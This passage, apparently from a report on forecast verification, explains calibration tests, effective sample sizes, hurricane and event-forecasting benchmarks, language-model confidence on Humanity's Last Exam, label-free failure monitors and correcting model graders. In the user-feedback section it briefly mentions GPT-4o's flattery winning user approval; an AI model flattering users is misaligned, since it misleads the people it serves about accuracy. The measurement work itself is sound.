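In one study, detecting a calibration error of 2% at a 5% false alarm rate took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500 answers, the tests could reliably detect only errors above 10%. The best method in the study put an equal number of answers in each bin and used as many bins as possible while the calibration curve still rose. Requiring the curve to rise is close to the assumption that Dimitriadis and colleagues make.

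These figures are much higher than those in the table above because the test has to cover faults anywhere on the curve. An operator who only wants to know if a system is overconfident on average can skip the bins and compare the average stated confidence with the overall share of correct answers. With n forecasts, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.5/√n. For the 92 Niamey forecasts, that limit is 5.2 points, so the comparison can detect an average bias of about 15 points with 80% power.

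Testing the average overconfidence takes considerably fewer answers even in the setting that Roelofs and colleagues simulated. They spread the stated confidence evenly from 0 to 100% and set the true accuracy at confidence c to c raised to some power. With a power above 1, the model is overconfident at every level between 0 and 100%. A calibration error of 2% then corresponds to an average overconfidence of about 1.8 points, which a test of the average would detect with roughly 4,000 answers. For an error of 10%, about 150 answers would be enough.

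The average test works well there because all the errors point the same way. It would have missed the errors in The Weather Channel's later summer forecasts, which nearly cancelled. A test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958 would have caught them. It fits a simple curve to the outcomes. The curve's intercept shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall, and its slope shows whether they are too extreme or not extreme enough. The Weather Channel's later forecasts were not extreme enough, since it rained less often than forecast when the stated chance was low and more often when it was high.

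It makes sense for most operators to test the average first, then the slope, and to test the full curve only when they have thousands of cases. The first two tests will miss a fault confined to a narrow range of confidence, but a small sample would not have revealed it anyway.

### Errors that no fixed sample can rule out

Some calibration faults can go undetected even in a very large sample. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proved that a test is guaranteed to detect miscalibration only if the error changes smoothly with the stated confidence.

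A miscalibrated system can look calibrated in a sample of 1,000 answers. Suppose a system states its confidence to six decimal places, and is right ten percentage points more often than it states when the last digit is even and ten points less often when it is odd. Hardly any confidence value occurs twice in the sample, so the answers have to be grouped with others of similar stated confidence. Each group contains about as many even last digits as odd ones, so the errors cancel and the group looks calibrated.

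An analyst who suspected this pattern could find it by sorting the answers by last digit. But there are infinitely many such patterns, and an analyst who searched for all of them would find one by luck in any sample. Assuming that the curve has no jumps does not help, because a continuous curve can still rise and fall arbitrarily fast. Any particular curve of this kind can eventually be detected with enough data, but for every sample size there are others that oscillate too fast to be detected.

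Lee and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how fast the error can change. Their test groups the forecasts into bins at several widths. At each width it calculates the squared calibration error, subtracts the part that luck would produce, and compares the result with what a calibrated model would give. If the result at any width is too large, the test rejects calibration. Wide bins are better at detecting broad faults, and narrow bins at detecting faults in a small range of confidence.

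Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, avoid the smoothness assumption by measuring how far the stated probabilities would have to move to become calibrated. In the six-decimal example this distance is almost zero, because rounding to the nearest 1% would mix even and odd digits and remove the fault. Halving the smallest error detectable by this measure takes four times as many forecasts. For binned calibration error, they show that it takes at least about 5.7 times as many. Their measure suits an operator who doesn't mind errors that rounding would remove, which few users would notice.

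A system that states only round numbers is easier to check, because each value recurs. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, the error of their pooled curve shrinks with the square root of the sample size when the forecasts come from a fixed set of values, but with the cube root when they can take any value. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data in the first case and eight times as much in the second.

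### Effective sample size

All these calculations assume independent cases, but weather on successive days is not independent. Wilks (2010), in *Sampling distributions of the Brier score and Brier skill score*, showed that this dependence makes uncorrected confidence intervals for both scores too narrow and makes chance differences look significant. The effect is larger for rare events and for accurate forecasts, because accurate forecasts of persistent weather must also persist. It is smaller for the skill score than for the Brier score.

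The usual correction replaces the number of cases with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information. Suppose that errors on neighbouring days have a correlation of r, and that the correlation falls by the same factor with each further day. Then for the average error

effective sample size = n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

Suppose an operator has 600 forecasts of 80%, the event occurred after 76% of them, and r is 0.5. The effective sample size is then 600 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 200.

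| | Treated as independent | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 600 | 200 |
| Standard error | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Distance from 80% | 2.4 standard errors | 1.4 standard errors |
| Verdict at 5% | miscalibrated | could be luck |

If the operator ignored the dependence, the false alarm rate would be about 26%, not the intended 5%. Detecting a true frequency of 70% with the intended error rates would take 411 forecasts instead of 137.

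Calibration verdicts depend on whether forecast errors persist, and they may not persist even when the weather does. In *Theory and tools of statistical forecast verification*, Buschow and Bröcker (2023) define a good probability forecast as the probability of the event given everything known when the forecaster issues it. Someone who meets this standard one day ahead learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Their errors are not serially correlated, because if yesterday's error made an error in the same direction more likely today, they would already have allowed for it. But a forecaster working five days ahead has to issue several more forecasts before learning the first outcome, so a single surprise can cause errors in all of them.

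### Many forecasts of a few hurricanes

Hurricane forecasts are an extreme case. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (August 2026) reports that the company's WeatherNext model predicts tropical cyclones three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. In 2026 the model produced up to 1,000 possible futures for each storm, from which forecasters could read probabilities.

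The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for every active storm every six hours, up to five days ahead. Successive five-day forecasts therefore share 114 of their 120 hours. If a model misjudges the winds that steer a storm, it will probably misplace the storm in the same direction in several forecasts in a row. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, count 240 official Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but the season had only 13 tropical storms, an average of about 18 forecasts per storm.

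The effective sample size lies between 13 and 240. Suppose each of the 240 forecasts had given an 80% chance of some event. If they were all independent, the test described earlier would usually detect an error of seven or eight points. If every storm counted only once, the error would have to be about 33 points to be detected as often. Running 1,000 scenarios gives finer probabilities and a better view of unlikely outcomes, but it doesn't narrow this range, because each storm still takes only one path.

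The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the average of DeepMind's scenarios slightly outperformed the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. DeepMind's model was not available early in the season, so the comparison omits the first two storms and covers at most eleven.

A simple remedy is to count storms instead of individual forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau and Renard, 2026) compared probability forecasts of storm location and found that the DeepMind model beat ECMWF's ensemble for 90% of the storms evaluated in 2025. If two models were equally good, one or the other would win at least nine storms out of ten by luck only about 2% of the time, so even ten storms can provide decent evidence when the result is this lopsided. An analyst can also build simulated seasons by drawing storms at random,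 keeping each storm's forecasts together, and see how often the advantage disappears.

Storms in one season are not fully independent either, since they share the same ocean temperatures and large-scale winds, so success in another season and ocean is stronger evidence than more forecasts of the same storms. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reported in September that DeepMind's track forecasts were again the best available, this time in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific.

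### Pooling unlike climates

When one place or season has too few cases, combining several enlarges the sample, but it can also make forecasters appear to have skill they lack.

A forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain every day in a desert town where it rains on 10% of days, and a 70% chance every day in a tropical town where it rains on 70%. The forecasts are useless for planning in either town, and the skill score in each is zero. If an analyst pools equal numbers of days from both towns, the base rate is 40%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The pooled Brier score is the average of the two towns' scores, 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.15. The pooled skill score is then 1 − 0.15/0.24, or 38%, although the forecaster has only shown that one town is wetter than the other.

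This is slightly more than The Weather Channel's 36% for same-day forecasts. That score used a single base rate of 18% for 42 cities and all seasons, so some of it, though maybe only a small share, probably reflects differences in climate. For example, if the cities' own base rates had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, using each city's base rate instead would lower the score to about 33%.

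The solution is to compare each forecast with a baseline for its own place and season before combining the results. The National Hurricane Center does something similar for storms. Its baseline for track forecasts, CLIPER5, predicts each storm's path from past storms and the storm's current motion, without information about the rest of the atmosphere. If CLIPER5 does unusually well in a season, that season's storms were easy to predict, so a model gets less credit for small errors. From 1990 to 2009, CLIPER5's errors accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variation in official forecast errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues consider CLIPER5 an imperfect but suitable baseline for a whole season, though probably less useful for a single storm.

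## Language models that state probabilities

Unlike weather services, language models usually don't give a probability with their answers. To check a model's calibration, evaluators first have to obtain a probability from it, and the result depends partly on how they obtain it. They can then score the probabilities on questions with known answers or on forecasts of future events.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

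A language model computes a probability for every word fragment, or token, that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, an analyst can read off the probability of the token "B" and treat it as the model's confidence in that answer. This is harder with longer answers. If each of an answer's ten tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so a wordier version of the same answer looks less certain. Researchers can correct for length, but each probability still applies to only one wording, so the probability of a single answer is split between "Paris" and "It's Paris". *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that companies often withhold token probabilities for their commercial models.

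The second way is to prompt the model for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. This works with any model, but the stated confidence is itself generated text and may be only weakly related to whatever the model computes about its own accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for patterns in models' internal activations, the intermediate numbers a network produces. One pattern gave a well-calibrated indication of whether the answer was right. The pattern that governed the stated confidence was almost unrelated to the first, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Adjusting the stated confidence to match the first pattern improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

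The third way is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness switched on, and count how often the answers agree. If 16 of 20 runs give the same answer, the confidence is 80%. This takes much more compute than asking once, and on free-form questions someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. A bigger problem is that agreement measures consistency rather than correctness. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer in all 20 runs.

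Training a model to predict its own accuracy only partly solves this problem. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to do this on factual multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the models' predictions tracked their true accuracy. In other subjects, the predictions tracked how concentrated the models' answers were, so they would not generally reveal a mistake that a model makes consistently.

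An operator should therefore check the calibration of the number that the product uses. If an application sends a question to a human whenever the model's stated confidence is below 70%, good calibration of the model's token probabilities does not show that its stated confidence is well calibrated.

### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers call the binned calibration error from the previous section the expected calibration error, or ECE. Its formula is

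ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | average confidence in bin b − share of right answers in bin b |

where bin b holds n_b of the n answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives 100 answers, which fall into three bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 9 (45%) | 10 points |
| 70–80% | 40 | 75% | 30 (75%) | 0 |
| 90–100% | 40 | 95% | 34 (85%) | 10 points |

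The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 points.

The middle bin looks perfect, but it could contain 20 answers at 71% confidence, 18 of them right, and 20 answers at 79%, 12 of them right. The first group would be right 90% of the time and the second 60%, so the model's confidence would be 19 points too low for the first group and 19 points too high for the second. Splitting that bin at 75% would raise the ECE from 6 points to 13.6 without any change in the model.

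Some researchers square the gaps before averaging them, then take the square root of the average. This root-mean-square version gives more weight to large gaps and is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. In the example, it is 7.7 points. Results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Both versions normally test only the answer the model chose. In *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) call this confidence calibration and warn that it is much weaker than requiring the probabilities of all possible answers to be right.

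### Calibration before and after training for users

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the format was right. But OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that calibration can worsen with further training. On part of a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, the ECE of GPT-4's token probabilities rose from 0.7 points after its initial training on text to 7.4 points after the training that turned it into an assistant.

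This is unusually direct evidence of drift in confidence, because it compares the same model on the same kind of question before and after an update.

The confidence a model states when asked can differ from its token probabilities. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work on models trained with human feedback in which the stated confidence was more reliable. Most recent tests use stated confidence.

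### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that nearly a thousand subject experts wrote for the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The questions cover dozens of subjects, and most need a short exact answer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results for more than fifty models, including each model's root-mean-square calibration error. Each model gives an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and another model checks the answer against the key.

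When the exam appeared in early 2025, models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points. By late November 2026, the leading entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The second-place entry had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had nearly the same accuracy as the second-place entry but an error of 51. Question difficulty therefore can't explain all of the error.

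Scale's list also offers the nearest thing to a record of calibration across successive versions. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* copied parts of it in August 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. The last column below is an estimate of the average confidence each model stated, obtained by adding its calibration error to its accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated average confidence |
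|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.5% | 71 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |

The estimate works if a model is overconfident by a similar amount at every level of confidence. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the average confidence of four OpenAI models, so the estimate can be checked for them. It comes within three points for each model.

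If the estimates are about right, stated confidence hardly changed within any of the three families. The calibration error fell by 24 points from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.7 because the newer model got more answers right. A further rise in accuracy could almost eliminate the error, again with little change in stated confidence. Claude Fable 5.2, a later Anthropic model, gets 80.2% right on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, so a model with an average confidence of 83% there would look almost perfectly calibrated at that accuracy.

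Newer models are not always better calibrated. In July 2026 ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models and found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had by far the worst Brier score, behind models from the older 2.5 generation. An operator who switches to a new version should measure calibration again, even if the new version is more accurate.

### Whether the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones

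The confidences that OpenAI's o3 stated on Humanity's Last Exam were not significantly better calibrated than random numbers. Han and colleagues at Scale kept o3's answers but replaced each stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. The calibration error was 36, compared with 34 for o3's own confidences. When o3 came out in April 2025, its error of 34 had seemed to be a breakthrough because the company's earlier o1 had an error of 83.

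The o1 model stated high confidence on most questions, while o3's stated confidence was spread almost evenly over the whole range. Both models got most questions wrong, so o3's lower average confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. But o3 was not noticeably more accurate when its confidence was high. In the terms used to verify weather forecasts, it was better calibrated than o1 but had almost no resolution.

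The Brier score depends on both. In their test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private four-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. The models answered every question three times, each time giving a probability from 0 to 100 that the answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% every time.

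One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, nearly the same as Gemini. The volunteer got fewer answers right but was better at judging which ones were right. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% for every answer. Measured against those baselines, the volunteer's skill score was about 50% and Gemini's about 28%. A single volunteer can't represent people in general, and running each model three times on the same 200 questions does not produce 600 independent questions.

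A model can also be badly calibrated and still state useful probabilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave a leading model 87 open research problems in mathematics. The model's stated chance of resolving them averaged 61.7%, but it resolved nine (10.3%). Its expected calibration error was 51.3 points, almost exactly the gap between those two percentages, so it was overconfident at practically every level of stated confidence. Its Brier score was 0.351, nearly four times the 0.092 it would have scored by stating 10.3% every time.

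However, if you pick one resolved and one unresolved problem at random, there is a 71% chance that the model gave the resolved one the higher probability, compared with 50% if its probabilities were random. An operator could therefore lower the probabilities and still use them as a rough guide to which problems are worth attempting. Because there were only nine successes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just above 50% to about 90%.

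### Why exam results transfer poorly

The exam includes only questions that several leading models failed or, if the question was multiple choice, answered no better than chance. This selection makes models look more overconfident than they are. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If the organisers keep only the 200 it missed, its accuracy on the finished exam is zero, but its confidence is still 80%.

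Scale Labs describes the high errors at the exam's launch as strong evidence that the models were making things up. Some of that error came from how the questions were selected. Later models weren't used in the selection, but they probably share some of their predecessors' mistakes, so the selection should still raise their errors, though by less.

Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because a confident correct answer is marked wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Those two subjects make up 18% of the exam, so the problem might affect about 5% of the questions, too few to explain a calibration error of 40 or 50 points.

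The mix of questions matters more. Han and colleagues also tested o3 on GSM8K, a collection of simple mathematics problems, where it was right 96.7% of the time but stated an average confidence of 84%. It was therefore about 13 points underconfident on GSM8K, after being about 35 points overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam. If roughly one question in four came from Humanity's Last Exam and the rest from GSM8K, its average confidence would match its accuracy. Nobody can tell which of these results applies to a deployed service without knowing what its users ask.

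The prompt also affects calibration. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence as well as their answer, o3 did not supply the explanation, but its average confidence on GSM8K rose from 84% to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9, while its accuracy stayed the same. A developer who rewrites a prompt could change a model's calibration by accident.

A weather service has an easier task, because next year's rain in Baltimore will be much like last year's. Silva Filho and colleagues mostly limit their survey of calibration methods to this situation, where a system is used in the setting in which it was calibrated. Exam results are useful for comparing versions of a language model under one fixed prompt. To find out whether the model is right 80% of the time when it tells its own users it is "80% sure", an operator needs a sample of those users' questions with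 checked answers.

### ForecastBench

Forecasts of real events avoid the problem of an exam written in advance, because nobody knows the answers when the model responds. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench continually collects new questions and scores the forecasts as events unfold. Its market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and a program generates its dataset questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The benchmark compares models with a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests.

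The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model tested. A later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported a gap of 0.017. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was from the startup Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind.

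The leaderboard now uses a Brier Index. Epoch AI describes it as giving 0% to a forecaster who is always completely wrong, 50% to an uninformed guess, and 100% to a perfect forecaster. According to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, the superforecasters scored 69.3 that month and the company's model scored 67.7. If the index is one minus the square root of the Brier score, which fits all three reference points, those scores correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.094 and 0.104.

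A statistically indistinguishable result does not show that two forecasters are equally accurate. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as favourable to the superforecasters as the one observed 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, the figures are 14% to 16%, so the evidence still favours the superforecasters but is not conclusive.

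The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024 and answered none of the questions given to the latest models. To compare the two groups, the institute adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions. It acknowledges that the adjusted comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

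Early results can also mislead. Systems appear on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of their dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, but only one did in April, after more questions had resolved. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this result. Still, when a leaderboard has many systems, the early leaders are likely to include some lucky ones, which tend to fall in rank as more questions resolve.

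The market questions also have a weakness: ForecastBench shows the systems the current market price, so a system that copies it will be about as well calibrated as the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with those prices. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better after a correction for the number of tests.

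If a system could earn its score by copying market prices, the score is little evidence of how it would do on a question with no market. The skill score from weather verification corrects for this if the baseline is the market price instead of the base rate, because a system that copies the price then scores zero.

### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting website Metaculus compares AI systems with its own professional forecasters. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in spring 2026, 173 bots made forecasts on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus combined the ten professionals into one team and the ten bots that did best on the other questions into another.

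It compares the teams with a score based on the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. Zero means equal performance, and a negative score means that the bots did worse:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
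| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The intervals for the first four seasons come from *AI forecasting in 2026*. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots scored −0.26 in the summer 2026 season, a statistically insignificant result (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so the test would have missed a true difference of six points more often than not.

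The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but the differences since then are too small to show who is better. Individual professionals still took the top four places in summer 2026, ahead of every individual bot. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds, such as what would happen if a certain party won an election.

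### Many questions on one theme

All these comparisons depend on how many independent questions a tournament has. Suppose it has twenty questions, each about whether a different company's share price will be higher at the end of the month. If the market then crashes, nearly all the answers will be "no", and a system that gave high probabilities of a rise will get bad scores on nearly all the questions for what is essentially one mistake.

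If n questions fall into themes of m questions each, and errors within a theme have a correlation of r, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

For example, 200 questions in ten themes of twenty, with a correlation of 0.3 between questions on the same theme, carry as much information as 200 / 6.7, or about 30, independent questions. The standard error of the average bias is then up to 9 percentage points instead of 3.5. Adding more questions on the same ten themes barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 10 / 0.3, or about 33. Spreading the 200 questions over twenty themes of ten would raise the effective sample size to about 54.

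Questions that a program generates from a few databases are especially likely to have this problem. The remedy, as with hurricanes, is to treat each theme as the unit of analysis. When two forecasters are compared, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores, and it is lower if both make the same mistake. But three AI systems that match the superforecasters on the same questions provide far less evidence than three independent confirmations would.

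### Forecasts that lean towards the middle

The methods for checking weather forecasts transfer almost completely to event forecasts. Tournament organisers define the event and the deadline in advance, the outcome can be checked afterwards, and a proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities. However, tournaments mostly publish rankings, which do not separate calibration from resolution. A system that moves every forecast towards 50% could rank well without anyone noticing the fault.

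Suppose a forecaster's evidence always justifies either 10% or 90%, but the forecaster states 20% or 80%. This adds 0.01 (0.1²) to the Brier score, more than half of the 0.017 gap that once separated the best models from the superforecasters. In a reliability diagram, the points would lie below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right. A fixed correction, changing 20% to 10% and 80% to 90%, would remove all of this added error.

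There is some evidence of such a pull in answers to questions. On the unknowable facts in their test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the better models tended to state 25%, the chance that a random guess is right, although they were right far more often. For event forecasts, the pull may come from the instructions. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible advice, since most things don't change within a few months, but a bot that follows it too closely will understate the chance of change.

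Only a calibration curve can show whether that happens, and one season provides few cases for plotting it. Metaculus counts 63 yes-or-no questions among the 99 that bots and professionals shared in spring 2026. Even if all 63 were independent, they would be enough to reliably detect only an average bias of about 18 points or more. A bot that answered 300 yes-or-no questions a season and stated 80% on a tenth of them would take more than four seasons to collect the 137 cases needed to detect a ten-point error at that probability. By then its developer would probably have replaced the underlying model, and the count would have to start again.

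## Checking answers when outcomes are late, missing or graded by a model

Metaculus can score its bots because every question eventually resolves, but a chatbot's operator never learns whether most of its answers were right. For example, nobody reports back on whether a summary left out an important clause of a contract. To estimate how often the chatbot is wrong, the operator needs a substitute for the outcome.

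### Substitutes for an outcome

Some outcomes arrive late. If a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will die within 14 days of admission, it has to wait until the 14 days are up for everyone admitted in the same period before it checks the predictions. Checking only the settled cases sooner would mislead it, because three days after admission the only settled cases are the patients who have died, and the death rate among them is 100%.

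Other outcomes are missing because of what the system did. A bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. If a model's warning leads doctors to save a patient, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

User feedback comes quickly, but only from users who choose to give it. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and 5% of users who get a wrong answer rate it, while 1% of the others rate theirs. Users then rate 50 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so 36% of the rated answers are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. Users also can't report errors they don't notice, and they may approve of an answer for reasons other than accuracy, as a later section shows with ChatGPT's goblins and GPT-4o's flattery.

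In a random audit, people check answers drawn at random from all the traffic. This removes the selection bias, but reviewers still make mistakes and can easily pass a wrong answer that is fluent. An operator who audits mainly complaints loses this advantage unless they record each answer's chance of being picked and weight the results accordingly. The main drawback is cost. If about 8% of answers are wrong, an audit of 400 has a margin of error of ±2.7 percentage points.

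Another language model can grade every answer cheaply, but its mistakes may lean in one direction, in which case grading more answers won't cancel them out.

### D3M, an alarm without outcomes

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a monitor designed to work without outcomes. It checks only the new inputs to a classifier, such as the 14-day mortality model, and raises an alarm when the classifier's accuracy has probably fallen.

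The method relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. For patients like those in the training data, these models mostly agree, because the data constrain them. For unfamiliar patients, the data leave more room and the predictions diverge. D3M measures this disagreement as follows:

1. Train the classifier with a final layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each patient instead of a single score. The deployed prediction is based on the average.
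2. Take a batch of patients who resemble the training data but were not part of it. Draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the plausible scores.
3. For each set, count how often it differs from the deployed predictions, and record the highest rate of disagreement among the 5,000.
4. Repeat this for 1,000 batches to find out how high the figure normally goes.
5. Calculate the same figure for each batch of new patients, and raise an alarm if it is higher than 90% of the normal values.

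The last step sets the false alarm rate at about 10%, so a hospital that tested one batch a day would get about three false alarms a month if nothing had changed. A later section covers this problem.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which accuracy was known to fall. The heart disease model learned from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, and then met patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. An image classifier met a newly collected set of photographs, and a cancer detector met tissue slides from a different hospital. D3M detected the fall this often:

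| Cases in the batch | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

These rates somewhat overstate the method's performance because they exclude training runs that produced monitors with too many false alarms. The researchers repeated the procedure until they had ten runs with a false alarm rate below 10%. A hospital would have to screen its own monitor in the same way. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for heart disease at 50 patients. An older method, Detectron, did better at 50 cases on two of the three datasets, but it needs the original training data during monitoring, which is awkward when the data are patient records.

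The hospital test used records of more than 200,000 patients from a database that Nguyen and colleagues identify on their project page as GEMINI. A mortality model trained on older records stayed about as accurate in each half-year up to 2021, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, while several methods that look for any change in the data raised many. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included patients over 85, accuracy fell, and D3M raised more alarms as the share of older patients grew.

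D3M can't detect a change in the relation between the inputs and the true outcomes. Suppose a new treatment halves deaths among patients with certain laboratory results. The patients' records look the same as before and the plausible models agree as much as before, so D3M raises no alarm, even though the mortality predictions are now far too high. The mathematical guarantees explicitly assume that no such change occurs. D3M can also miss cases where all the plausible models make the same mistake. If the classifier was poor to begin with, the plausible models may already disagree so much on familiar patients that new disagreement doesn't stand out.

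The method does not yet work for language models that classify by following a prompt. Operators of chatbots mostly have to rely on graders.

### Correcting for a grader's errors

Suppose a model grader flags the chatbot answers that it judges wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. The true share of wrong answers is then

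true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders. If a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% and flags 12% of answers, the true error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2%. Of every 1,000 answers, about 82 are wrong, and the grader flags 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 918 right answers, so more than a third of its flags are mistaken.

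If an update by the grader's developer then lowers its specificity to 93%, the grader still flags 74 wrong answers in every 1,000 answers but now flags 64 right ones. The flagged rate rises to about 13.8% although the monitored chatbot has not changed. An operator who grades 10,000 answers a week would see a jump of almost four standard errors from one week to the next. Correcting the flagged rate with the old specificity gives 10.4%, so the chatbot still appears to give a quarter more wrong answers than before.

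A grader's errors, like errors in an exam's answer key, can make a model look overconfident. When a perfectly calibrated model marks answers "99% sure", 99% of them are right. The original version of the grader passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so only about 94% of these answers appear right.

The denominator of the formula measures how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags right and wrong answers equally often. Because the formula divides by it, a small denominator magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. Error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one grader's denominator on biology questions was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. A comparison that assumed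 the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence. An operator who replaces the chatbot should therefore measure the grader's error rates again, even if the grader stays the same.

### How accurate and stable graders are

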